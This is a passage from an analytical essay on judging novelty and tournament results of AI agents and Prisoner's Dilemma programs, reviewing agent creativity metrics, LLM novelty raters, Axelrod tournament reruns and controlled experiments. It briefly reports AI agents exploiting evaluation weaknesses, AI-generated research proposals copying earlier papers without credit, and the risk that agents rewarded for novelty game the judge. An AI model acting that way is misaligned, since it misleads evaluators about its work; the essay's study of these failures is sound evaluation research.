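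The researchers checked the distance measure in two ways. First, they compared each of 50 programs with a version that had renamed variables and with one that used a different algorithm or implementation. The average distance was 1 for the renamed versions and 9.75 for the others, so the measure mostly ignores superficial changes. People rated which version was further from the original in eight of these cases, and its ranking matched theirs in six. Second, the researchers compared each of three published methods with a closely related method and a more radical one. The measure's ranking matched a specialist's every time, but three cases are far too few to rely on. Both checks also test only whether two given methods differ, not whether anyone has used a method before.

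### New to the agent and new to Kaggle

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared agents with a much larger body of human work. They used ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Each had between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks, which are programs that contestants share with their notes. Following Boden, they measured separately whether a solution was new to the agent and whether it was new to history, which in practice meant new compared with these notebooks.

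They split each run into episodes. An episode starts when the agent proposes a plan and ends when its code gets a valid score. Each episode gets three measurements:

- **P-creativity** compares the episode with all earlier ones in the same run. GPT-5 gives 0 for repeating an approach, 1 for a new mix of parts the agent has already used, 2 for a new element within the same general approach, 3 for doing both at once, and 4 for changing how the agent represents the problem.
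- **H-creativity** compares the episode with human work. Embeddings find the most similar notebooks, and GPT-5 then compares the methods on six aspects and gives a score from 0 to 4. An aspect counts as different only if the agent differs from every one of those notebooks.
- **Impact** is (score − baseline) / (top human score − baseline), where the baseline is the score of the competition's sample submission.

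An agent can get high P-creativity without any original ideas. Under the grading instructions, replacing a convolutional network with a transformer earns a 4, although both are standard. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) describes an even simpler measure, the share of attempts that propose something the agent hasn't already tried in that run. In its strictest form, any new value for a setting counts as a new idea, such as changing a learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0011. A coarser form depends only on which settings the agent changed.

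The H-creativity results appear to show that agents are more original than the best human contestants:

| Whose solutions | Average H-creativity |
|---|---|
| Bronze-medal notebooks | 0.29 |
| Silver-medal notebooks | 0.52 |
| Gold-medal notebooks | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, in two harnesses | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as the gold medallists, but only 17 of its 80 runs performed well enough for a medal. The medal-level notebooks are also a weak standard of originality. People submitted them after the competitions ended, when they could read everyone else's public code, and reusing the best of it was a sensible way to get a high score.

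The last row comes from a check in which the researchers took solutions that agents had written for one competition and scored them for novelty as if they were entries in another with a different kind of data. Bhushan and colleagues note that GPT-5's real entries scored well below these, which suggests that they weren't novel merely because they were irrelevant to the task. That is reasonable, but the check also exposes a flaw in the measure, because solutions to the wrong problem scored highest. Some of GPT-5's lead over the medallists could come from choices that don't suit the task.

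In one run on the cassava leaf disease task, the agent scored 4 for H-creativity in its fourth episode, then refined that approach for six more episodes without improving accuracy. More generally, changes in P-creativity from one episode to the next barely correlated with changes in impact (−0.02 for GPT-5).

The evidence for the P-creativity measure is fairly good. Three trained annotators rated 300 episodes on the same scale and agreed with each other reasonably well. GPT-5's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best embedding distance. GPT-5 didn't favour longer programs or its own work. But Bhushan and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings for H-creativity, the measure behind their most striking result. Annotators may be able to tell whether an agent has changed its approach without knowing whether anyone else has used the new one.

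### Asking a model how original an idea is

A language model can also rate originality without a set of known solutions. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested how such ratings relate to results. The benchmark has seven research competitions from machine-learning conferences, on subjects such as predicting rainfall and making a model forget part of its training data. An agent's main score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry that it closes.

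The best agent, which ran an experimental Gemini model from late 2024, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap, counting the best of eight attempts at each task. Most of this came from rainfall prediction, where it closed 43.1%, while it averaged 3.7% on the other six tasks. These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

OpenAI's o1 model read each program, described the idea behind it, and rated that idea from 1 to 5 on innovativeness and other qualities. The correlation between innovativeness and measured performance was −0.06, so a high innovativeness rating shouldn't be taken as a sign that a method works. The ratings could still be accurate, because a new idea can easily fail.

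Ratings like this can reward good presentation. In one of the systems that Liu and Zhai tested, a language model rates a paper's novelty from 1 to 10, using the paper and information about similar earlier work. Its ratings correlated with reviewers' scores for technical novelty at 0.69, by far the best result of the systems tested. But the correlation barely changed when Liu and Zhai replaced the information about earlier work with that of a randomly chosen paper. And when the collection of earlier work contained an exact copy of the paper, the rating fell only 28% of the time. The ratings apparently reflected how good the title and abstract sounded, and reviewers' novelty scores also depend heavily on a paper's overall quality.

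Perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly, is no better as a measure of novelty. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested it with four models. Their scores closely matched each other but had little or no correlation with people's judgments of novelty, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a novelty score is right. Perplexity would also be high for nonsense or for an old idea in strange words.

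*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. Three models rate each idea twice. They have to search the web, name the papers they compare the idea with, and look for work that undercuts it before they give a high score. They score the idea's distance from earlier work and its obviousness separately. But a rater will still overrate an old idea if its search misses the paper that already contains it.

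### Asking experts to look for copying

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) shows how often that can happen. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated research documents and to assume that the ideas might be copied. Thirty-six were new proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics the experts knew well, and the other 14 were examples earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do.

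The experts rated each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4s and 5s as plagiarism, and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm each case. These authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), including 5 of the 14 published examples. The total rises to 18 (36%) if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the earlier papers' authors.

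One of the published examples proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was a weighted adjacency matrix, a standard table of how strongly items are connected. The rest of the proposal also matched an existing paper. Expert reviewers in the original study, who were rating novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source, had missed the match.

The instructions may have made the experts too suspicious, and the researchers who wrote four earlier papers lowered the experts' ratings by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also didn't give the experts any human-written proposals, so we can't tell whether people copy less. A rating of 4 describes a recombination, and many published papers would get one if they didn't cite their sources. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some copying. Experts are most likely to overrate the novelty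 of ideas from fields they don't know.

Automated detectors did poorly, mainly because they had trouble finding the source. To test them, researchers had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were given both the copy and the original, each recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the original with an academic search engine, Claude caught 51% and GPT-4o caught 69%. OpenScholar, a research search tool, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies they were given. Newer models can probably search better. The test included only copies, so it didn't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag an original proposal as a copy.

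*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) measures novelty by combining a model's classification with human review. It covers 252 solutions that seven models produced for research and engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into eight categories, and the researchers reviewed every one it labelled novel. They kept the label only if the main idea clearly went beyond established approaches, and three solutions (1.2%) passed. Another 111 (44%) added several known techniques to a standard approach, and 16 (6.3%) exploited a weakness in the evaluation. One of the three novel solutions predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things were moving and correcting the errors.

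This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that GPT-5 is more original than gold medallists, because the models, tasks and standards of originality differ. A solution can be unlike the nearest Kaggle notebooks and still use only established methods. The 1.2% may also be too low, because the researchers reviewed only the solutions that the model had classified as novel and would have missed any original idea it had put in another category.

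### What would validate a novelty score?

A novelty score should first pass tests with known answers. Liu and Zhai's test of adding copies to the collection is a good start. One system they examined, OpenNovelty, writes an assessment and cites earlier work to support it, and it did well on the test. It traced every exact copy and at least 96% of paraphrases to their source, caught 76% to 78% of cases where the claims were scattered across several papers, and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers.

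For programs, the tests should include the mistakes that these measures are known to make. With the Axelrod library, for example, the examiners could score:

- Tit for Tat in deliberately strange code
- Champion's 1980 strategy with a new name and a new description
- a recombination of three strategies from the library
- a program that plays at random
- an established strategy such as DBS, compared only with strategies older than it

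The first two should score close to zero, and the recombination should score lower once its three sources are in the collection. The random player shouldn't score highly just for being unlike good strategies. DBS should score highly. This test is needed because a measure that gives everything a low score would pass all the others. When the examiners add DBS itself to the collection, its score should drop to zero.

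The examiners would need many such cases. A measure that gets three out of three right could still have an error rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. It would have to get about 60 right in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%.

Evaluators should also compare the novelty score with the findings of specialists who have searched for prior art. The specialists shouldn't know how well each program performed, since that could affect their view of its originality. They should name the closest earlier method they found, so that others can check it. At least two specialists should assess each program independently, because a measure can't be expected to agree with specialists more than they agree with each other.

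Passing these tests on ordinary programs wouldn't show that the score is safe to use as a target. Bhushan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for P-creativity so that they keep exploring. An agent rewarded this way might learn to make pointless changes that the judge mistakes for new approaches. The examiners would therefore have to repeat the tests on programs from agents that were trying to raise the score.

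None of the measures described here has passed all of these tests. For now, a novelty score is probably best used to decide which programs an expert should examine first. The expert should also examine a random sample of low-scoring programs to find out what the score misses.

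## Would the same entry win another tournament?

Novelty scores are unreliable, and tournament ranks can be too. Axelrod ran his second iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament only once. Some of the programs made random moves, so another run with the same programs could have ended differently. Yet people often took Tit for Tat's win as evidence that it was the most robust strategy for the game.

### Rerunning the 1980 tournament

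Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's tournament 25,000 times, using his payoffs and match lengths. The Fortran code for the 63 programs (the entries plus a program that moves at random) is still online, but the code Axelrod used to run the final tournament is lost. The researchers changed the Fortran only enough for a modern compiler to accept it. The Axelrod library then called the original functions, so nobody had to rewrite a strategy from its description.

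| Program | Place in 1980 | Place by average score | Points per turn | Reruns won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| Borufsen's | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| Harrington's | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |
| Graaskamp and Katzen's | 6 | 9 | 2.810 | 1.0% |
| Champion's | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0% |

Five other programs won the remaining 2%. Tit for Tat was the best entry on average, so it was the right winner for the 1980 field. But the winner of any one tournament depends partly on chance, and with these shares of wins, two reruns would have the same winner only about half the time.

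Otto Borufsen's program usually plays like Tit for Tat, but it has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 turns it checks how cooperative the opponent has been and starts defecting if the opponent seems random or hostile. It had roughly a one in three chance of winning in 1980, and if it had won, Axelrod might have drawn different lessons about simplicity.

Tit for Tat's average lead over Borufsen's program is 0.017 points per turn, or about 2.6 points in a match of average length. How often each won suggests that averaging the results of about 20 tournaments would show fairly reliably which is better. Under Axelrod's design, each pair played only five matches.

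The first tournament was probably even closer. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* rebuilds its 15 programs and runs them with three seeds, the numbers that fix a computer's random choices. Each seed gives a different winner. Tit for Tat wins with one seed and comes third and fourth with the other two, and according to the documentation it typically doesn't win. This is weaker evidence than the reruns of the second tournament, because the original code is lost and some of the published descriptions are vague.

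### Champion's missing zero

Forty of the 63 programs changed rank in the reruns, most of them by one to three places. Two moved ten places, with a program called Tester rising from 46th to 36th and Danny Champion's falling from 2nd to 12th.

Luck probably doesn't explain Champion's fall, since his program outscored the programs now ranked second or third in only one of the 25,000 reruns. Knight and colleagues did find a bug in it. The program counts how often its opponent has cooperated, but the code never set this count to zero at the start of a match. When a tournament ran many matches in a row, the count could carry over from the previous opponent. The new opponent would then look more cooperative than it was, and the program would forgive too much.

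A corrected version placed 12th in the reruns, so the bug doesn't explain that low rank. Nobody knows whether the bug affected the high rank in 1980. If Axelrod's software restarted the program for each match, the count would have begun at zero anyway.

Any tournament between programs written by agents could have the same problem. To prevent it, the organisers can restart every program before each match and check that the results stay the same when the matches are played in a different order.

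### How much the field mattered

Rerunning a tournament shows how much luck affects the result, but not how other entrants would have changed it. To test that, Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies from the Axelrod library to the original 63 from 1980 and played all 272 against each other, with 250 repetitions at each match length. They then worked out the winner of every field made by adding one to four of the newcomers to the original 63, counting only the matches between that field's members.

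| Newcomers | Possible fields | Tit for Tat first | Borufsen's first | A newcomer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

Adding one entry displaced Tit for Tat from first place in 32 of 209 cases. The added entry never won. Borufsen's program won in 31 of the 32 cases, and had evidently scored higher than Tit for Tat against the added entry. Tit for Tat's lead of 0.017 points per turn is an average over about 63 opponents, so Borufsen's program can erase it by scoring roughly 1.1 points per turn more than Tit for Tat against a single opponent.

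One extra entry lowers Tit for Tat's chance of winning, although Knight and colleagues say the chance rises from 63% to about 85%. The 63% is the share of single tournaments it won, where luck affects the result, while the 85% is the share of fields it won when scores were averaged over many repetitions. With that much averaging, Tit for Tat would almost certainly win the unchanged field, so the 85% should be compared with nearly 100%. Knight and colleagues don't explain why the share rises again with four newcomers.

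Still, Tit for Tat was hard to displace while the original entries made up most of the field. But adding a small set of strategies from a 2012 tournament, which brought the field to about 73, put it in fourth place. The winner was a generous zero-determinant strategy. Zero-determinant strategies try to fix a relationship between their own score and their opponent's.

The 1980 field suited Tit for Tat because the other programs were so cooperative. Programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average, and the top ones cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Many entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won the first tournament and designed programs that resembled it or cooperated with it. The opponents were also less varied than one would expect from their number. Scores against five of the programs accounted for about 96% of the variation in overall scores.

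In the full field of 272, Tit for Tat came 57th. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won, and was one of 11 strategies in the top 16 that researchers had trained by computer. The leaders cooperated with each other but exploited weaker opponents. Borufsen's program was the best of the 1980 entries, in 16th place. Knight and colleagues conclude that Tit for Tat's continued success in slightly enlarged fields shows that the original field suited it unusually well, and that generalising from the 1980 tournament "is a mistake".

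### A small amount of noise

Noise changes the ranking even when the entries stay the same. If each move has a 1% chance of being flipped, an accident happens about once every 50 turns in a two-player match. Between two copies of Tit for Tat, the first accident starts a cycle of retaliation that lasts until another accident ends it or turns it into mutual defection. In a long match, they would average 2.25 points per turn instead of 3.

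The table gives the ranks that Knight and colleagues report for five of the 1980 programs:

| Program | 63 programs, 1980 | 63 programs, 1% noise | 272 programs, no noise | 272 programs, 1% noise | 272 programs, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 28 | 57 | 70 | 69 |
| Champion's | 2 | 44 | 85 | 126 | 156 |
| Borufsen's | 3 | 8 | 16 | 25 | 21 |
| 36th in 1980 | 36 | 3 | 22 | 10 | 3 |
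| 47th in 1980 | 47 | 1 | 28 | 5 | 18 |

(For Borufsen's program with 1% noise in the original field, the paper's chart gives 8th place and its text 10th.)

The program that came 47th in 1980 wins a rerun of that tournament with 1% noise, and comes fifth among 272 programs at the same noise level. A judge who went by its original rank would have dismissed it. The comparison is a little unfair to the other entrants, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned noise.

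### Short matches, and how to average them

The Axelrod-Python library project also ran 249 entries in matches of 200 turns and again in matches of random length, which had a 10% chance of ending after each turn and lasted ten turns on average. Tit for Tat fell only from 77th to 82nd. DBS, which builds a model of its opponent, fell from 13th to 188th. BackStabber fell from 25th to 186th because it defects in the last two turns, which it can do reliably only when the match length is known in advance. Defector came ninth in the random-length matches.

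Part of Defector's success seems to come from how the library averages scores. It apparently calculates points per turn for each match and then averages over matches, so a match that ends after one turn counts as much as a match of 30 turns. This rewards defecting at the start. Against Tit for Tat, always defecting earns 1.4 points per turn if all turns are weighted equally, but about 2.0 if all matches are. The published frequencies of each combination of moves imply that Defector earned about 2.33 points per turn in the tournament and Tit for Tat 2.69, but the scores used for the ranking are 2.79 and 2.67.

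Both methods are valid, but they measure different things, and here they rank Tit for Tat and Defector in opposite orders. Organisers who use random match lengths should therefore say which method they used.

### Thousands of random tournaments

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, varied both the field and the rules. They drew 11,400 random fields of 3 to 195 entries from a pool of 195 strategies. Each field played four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one with random match lengths, and one with both. They also randomized the number of turns, the noise level and the chance of a match ending. Most of the analysis covers tournaments where the noise and the chance of ending were at most 10%, because players hardly follow their own strategies at higher noise levels.

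To compare places in fields of different sizes, they used a normalised rank:

r = R / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of entries and R is the number of places an entry finished below the winner. The winner gets 0 and the last entry gets 1. Each strategy then has a distribution of ranks, summarised by its median.

An entry's median rank doesn't show how much its results varied between tournaments. Gradual, a strategy that punishes each new defection for longer than the last, has a better median rank than Tit for Tat in three of the four kinds of tournament. But its ranks are more spread out, so it sometimes did very well and sometimes very badly. DBS had a median rank of 0 (first place) in noisy tournaments, so it won at least half of those it entered. The paper infers that it won all of them, which the median doesn't show.

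Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no strategy did well in every kind of tournament, apart from a few that generalised better. One of these, Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, which researchers had trained with 5% noise, was in the top four by median rank in all four kinds, and its median was never worse than 0.048. No other strategy was in the top 15 in all four. So a strategy can do well across moderately different conditions, but this is rare, and these medians don't cover tournaments with heavier noise.

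### Revising Axelrod's advice

Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from his tournaments. Glynatsi and colleagues looked for the properties that went with a good rank in theirs, and arrived at five:

| Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious, meaning don't try to outscore the opponent | Be a little envious |
| Be nice, meaning never defect first | Be nice when there is no noise or matches are long |
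| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches and be generous when there is noise |
| Don't be too clever | Being clever is fine |
| n/a | Adapt to the environment, including the other entries |

The last piece of advice explains much of the rest. In most kinds of tournament, the winner typically cooperated about as often as the average entry in its field. Without noise, Tit for Tat comes close to this automatically because it copies each opponent, which may be why such a simple rule did so well in 1980. A strategy with a fixed tendency to cooperate will suit some fields and not others.

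The evidence for generosity is mixed. Among winners of noisy tournaments, the chance of cooperating after being exploited was often around a half, which is more generous than Tit for Tat. Across all entries, however, strategies that cooperated more often after being exploited tended to rank worse in every kind of tournament, including the noisy ones. Both findings could hold if moderate forgiveness helps but the most forgiving strategies rank badly enough to produce the overall trend.

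These properties are also only correlated with rank. The statistical models accounted for 37% to 54% of the variation in rank, depending on the kind of tournament. The properties can suggest what to try in a new strategy, but they can't replace testing it.

### Four rules for organisers

Organisers should repeat the tournament with many seeds and keep the result of each run as well as the average. The average shows which entry is best in that field, and the separate results show how often a single run would have named another winner. The extra runs take computing time but need no new programs.

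The organisers should also rank the entries in many smaller fields, each drawn at random from the full set of entrants. With the method Knight and colleagues used, once every pair has played, the organisers can calculate the results for millions of these fields without playing another match. An entry that ranks well in most of them is probably good against a wide range of opponents. An entry that ranks well only when certain opponents are present may be exploiting them.

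Organisers who sample opponents still have to judge what belongs in the field. Drawing evenly from a library treats the strategies people chose to contribute as representative of the opponents an entry will meet. Several of the library's strategies are close variants of one another, which can affect a ranking. Organisers could draw from groups of similar strategies instead, but then they have to choose the groups.

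Noise and match length should vary too, over a range chosen beforehand. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied match length in their tournaments with language models by giving matches a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. At 75%, most matches last a single round, so players have little opportunity to reward or punish each other.

The organisers can then report the distribution of normalised ranks for each condition, for example as a median and the range that holds the middle 90%. Combining all the conditions into one distribution would hide a failure like DBS's in short matches. The organisers should also publish the average scores, because ranks alone don't show how far apart the entries scored.

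### What "93rd of 226" means

BayesianForgiver's rank in the large tournament corresponds to a normalised rank of 92/225, or 0.41. How far might it move in another tournament?

Luck probably matters least. According to Hodges, BayesianForgiver makes no random choices, so in matches without noise, any luck in its score comes from its opponents' random choices. Suppose a third of its opponents play partly at random, and its score against each of these varies by 0.3 points per turn from match to match. Over 100 repetitions, the library project's usual number, its overall score would vary by only about 0.001 points per turn.

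However, in the middle of the table, a small change in score can mean a large change in rank. In the 200-turn results from Axelrod-Python, Tit for Tat and three of its variants hold places 77 to 80, within 0.0006 points per turn of each other, and places 71 to 81 span about 0.006 points. If Hodges's field was equally crowded, luck would move BayesianForgiver by about two places, while a gain of 0.01 points per turn (2 points per match) would move it up about 15. The difference in score between 93rd place and Win-Stay Lose-Shift's 108th may therefore be very small.

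The choice of opponents matters more. Hodges's tournament left out 18 of the library's 244 strategies. With those included, BayesianForgiver would have come 93rd if all 18 had finished below it and 111th if all had finished above it. So it could have placed anywhere from the top 38% to the top 45%, even if adding them didn't change the order of the others.

Results from small fields are even less informative. If 14 opponents were drawn at random from the 225 and everyone kept the same order as in the large tournament, BayesianForgiver would finish between third and tenth in about 97% of draws. Its sixth place of 15 is consistent with 93rd of 226, but also with a considerably better or worse place in the full library.

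Noise is the biggest unknown, because Hodges published no ranking with noise. Champion's program, which has a similar rule for forgiving, fell from 85th of 272 without noise to 126th with 1% noise and 156th with 5%. BayesianForgiver could do better, since its requirements for forgiveness differ, but that drop is a reason to doubt the pull request's claim of resilience until someone tests it. Short matches are easier to predict. BayesianForgiver rarely forgives early, so over ten turns it should play much like Tit for Tat and rank near it.

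BayesianForgiver's rank of 93rd out of 226 is a reasonable summary of how it did against most of the library in one set of conditions. A general claim about the strategy would require playing the 25,425 pairings at several noise levels and match lengths, then using the results to calculate its rank in thousands of randomly chosen groups of entrants.

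## Does a win show that the new idea is what worked?

Even if BayesianForgiver had finished near the top in all those tournaments, that would only show that it was a strong program. It was built around the idea that a player should forgive less when it has little evidence. But it also cooperates first, copies its opponent most of the time and uses settings found by a search, and any of these could explain a good rank.

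### Hooker's case against races

In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) compares most experiments on algorithms to track meets. A researcher races a new algorithm against the existing ones and publishes only if it wins. The race shows which program is faster but not why, because each programmer uses every trick they know. If two programs differ in ten ways, the result can't show which differences made one faster.

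The comparison may also be unfair. A new program may compete against a commercial one that took decades to develop, and nobody can say how much tuning the old program would need to match the tuning of the new one. Standard test problems also favour existing methods, since a problem often becomes standard after appearing in a paper about an algorithm that solved it.

Hooker instead proposes controlled experiments, which compare programs that differ in only one component. His example is the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes every formula in a set true. A common method picks a variable, tries it as true and then as false, simplifies the formulas after each choice, and backs up when a formula can no longer be made true. Its speed seems to depend on the rule for picking the next variable.

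Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations of why some rules work better than others. A good rule might lead to subproblems that probably have a solution, or it might make the subproblems as simple as possible. They built a mathematical model of each explanation to predict how rules would perform. Experiments refuted the first model's predictions and agreed with the second's. The programs were deliberately plain and slower than some already in the literature, so they would not have won a competition on speed, but the results gave people designing new rules some idea of what to aim for.

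He also advises researchers to measure whatever the explanation predicts. Both explanations made predictions about the size of the search, so the right measure was the number of search steps rather than running time, which also depends on the quality of the code. Tuning also stops being a question of fairness, because the settings become another variable in the experiment.

### What competitions are good for

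Hooker still sees value in competitions. He praises the DIMACS challenges, in which researchers submitted programs to run on a shared set of problems, partly because they encouraged more careful testing. He also thinks benchmarks suit development, where the aim is a good finished product. Someone who just needs a strong Prisoner's Dilemma player may not care why it is strong.

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter chooses what to vary, and Hooker admits that there is no easy way to tell which factors matter. An inventor could run a flawless experiment against a few convenient opponents and still reach a misleading conclusion. Competitions also guard against this problem, because a large field of other people's programs includes opponents the inventor would never have thought of.

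Part of Hooker's objection also applies less now. He complained that researchers spent countless hours polishing code for races when they could have been running experiments. A coding agent can do the polishing with little human effort, so researchers can now much more easily hold the race and run the experiments too. But an agent can also tune its own entry far more than a person would have the patience to.

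### Strategies trained on the field

Harper and colleagues took tuning about as far as it can go, choosing general forms for a strategy and letting a search fill in the details. For example, the strategy EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 bases each move on its opponent's first two moves, its opponent's last two and its own last two. A table gives the reply to each of the 64 possible combinations of those six moves. The search scores candidate tables by playing them against strategies from the Axelrod library. The researchers trained small neural networks and several other forms in similar ways.

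They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 turns per match, and did the same with 5% noise. These are the average points per turn, with ranks in brackets:

| Strategy | How people made it | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | Trained without noise | 2.955 (1st) | Outside the top 15 |
| Evolved HMM 5 | Trained without noise | 2.954 (2nd) | 2.392 (6th) |
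| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | Trained with noise | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 | Trained with noise | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |
| DBS | Written by hand | 2.857 (12th) | 2.573 (1st) |
| Omega TFT | Written by hand | 2.841 (15th) | 2.387 (8th) |

Without noise, trained strategies took the first eleven places, and Tit for Tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments. With noise, only DBS beat the best trained strategies.

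Training seems to have mattered more than the form of the strategy. Tables, neural networks and other designs all did well in tournaments without noise, and Harper and colleagues conclude that the choice of form wasn't critical. Two strategies come close to a controlled comparison. Both used the previous round, but only one also remembered the first round. That one scored 2.912 and the other 2.901. Remembering the first round may help a little, but the search trained each strategy separately and may have trained one better than the other.

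The scores probably overstate how good the trained strategies are, because some of the opponents in the tournament were also used in training. A candidate's score depends on its general quality and on how well it happens to suit those particular opponents. Searching for the highest score selects for both, but only general quality carries over to new opponents.

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good in general, but how well they fit one field of opponents varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 points per turn. The best will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.025 points per turn, above the average, and that whole lead should vanish against new opponents. If the candidates differ as much in general quality as in fit, about half of the winner's lead should survive. The search used by Harper and colleagues tries about 15,000 candidates at its default settings, compared with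 144 in Hodges's grid, so it has far more chances to find one that happens to fit the field.

EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 shows how such a fit could arise. Its replies throughout a match depend partly on the opponent's first two moves, so its table can store good responses to the training opponents that use a given opening. It then treats any new opponent with that opening the same way. At 5% noise, an accident also changes at least one of those two moves in about 10% of matches. Harper and colleagues also attribute the table's trouble with noise to accidents that disturb the patterns it relies on from the last two rounds.

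Still, much of the advantage probably carries over. Most of the trained strategies came from an older version of the library that lacked DBS and several other opponents, yet they outscored DBS when there was no noise. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 also won the tournament of 272 strategies, which included the 63 programs from 1980, only a few of which are on Harper and colleagues' list of players. This is encouraging but not a clean test, because most of the 272 came from the library. Harper and colleagues also warn that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

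Organisers could hold out some opponents or test strategies in several fields that nobody tuned for. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) took a similar approach, comparing the main strategies proposed since Tit for Tat in what they call varied and neutral environments.

### An attribution test for BayesianForgiver

Hooker's method is easy to apply here because changing the 2.5 in Hodges's code to 0 removes the new idea and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The test would compare this stripped version with the full strategy and with an old forgiving strategy.

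Champion's rule from 1980 is a good choice for the old strategy, because it also forgives according to the opponent's cooperation rate but has a fixed cut-off. The three numbers to tune are the length of its opening cooperation, the length of its Tit for Tat phase, and the cut-off. Trying six values for the first, four for the second and six for the third gives 144 combinations, as many as Hodges tried.

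The stripped version needs tuning too. Removing the uncertainty term stops the threshold from moving, but it also makes the threshold much lower on average, and either change could affect the score. The table shows what three versions would score over 200 rounds, calculated from the formula without playing a tournament:

| Opponent | Full strategy | Fixed threshold of 0.45 | Fixed threshold of 0.55 |
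|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 500 | 593 | 500 |
| Cooperates for 100 rounds, then defects | 315 | 300 | 318 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | about 440 | about 335 | about 430 |

Against the random player, cooperating earns 1.5 points per round on average and defecting earns 3, so forgiving a defection loses points. The version with a fixed threshold of 0.45 forgives about three quarters of the random player's defections, while the full strategy forgives about 6% and scores about 105 points more. But a fixed threshold of 0.55 gets nearly all of that gain without estimating uncertainty, so comparing only the first two versions would give the uncertainty term too much credit. The experimenters should therefore search for the fixed-threshold version's best threshold, with the same number of attempts and the same practice opponents as the full strategy had.

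All three strategies then play opponents that nobody used for tuning, and the experimenters decide beforehand how large a difference counts. The possible results would mean different things:

| Result on unseen opponents | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The full strategy beats both others | A cut-off that falls during the match helps against opponents like these |
| The full and stripped versions tie, and both beat Champion's rule | The uncertainty term adds nothing, and the gain comes from something else in the design, such as being able to forgive before move 25 |
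| The full strategy beats the stripped version but not Champion's rule | The term improves this design, but an old rule does as well without it |
| The stripped version beats the full strategy | The early caution costs more than it saves |
| All three tie | The term makes no visible difference, or the opponents rarely defect in ways that bring it into play |

Tit for Tat should play as well. If none of the three beats it, forgiveness itself isn't helping in that field.

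Even the first result wouldn't be enough to show that the Bayesian idea is what worked. The standard deviation shrinks mainly because more rounds have been played, so a simple schedule that lowers the cut-off as the match goes on might do equally well. The full strategy would have to beat such a schedule, tuned with the same effort, to show that estimating the uncertainty helps.

The experimenters should also check when the full strategy gains its lead and against which opponents. If caution under weak evidence explains the lead, most of it should come in the first few dozen rounds. A lead that appears only after round 100 would count against that explanation, even if the strategy won. They could build 12 kinds of opponent by combining three cooperation rates, early or late defections, and whether the opponent responds to punishment. This would show which opponents the uncertainty term helps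 against.

### How Southampton won

A program can also win without playing better than its rivals. The organisers of a 2004 competition marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work invited researchers to enter more than one program. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with agents that "collude, rather than compete".

The winners explain their method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007). Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that its teammates could recognise. When an ordinary member recognised the team's leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member nothing. Ordinary members always defected against strangers, which held down the scores of the leader's rivals. The leader played Tit for Tat against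 strangers.

Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs each, which made up 112 of the 223 entries according to *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by rival contestants Slany and Kienreich. The winning team leader scored 13% more than the best competing program.

Rogers and colleagues ran something close to an attribution test, because they entered ordinary Tit for Tat in the same noisy tournaments as the leader. With one helper and 18 other opponents, the leader scored 2.344 points per turn and Tit for Tat scored 2.207. With four helpers, the leader scored 2.568 and Tit for Tat 2.103. The two behaved almost identically towards players outside the team, so the leader's advantage came from its team.

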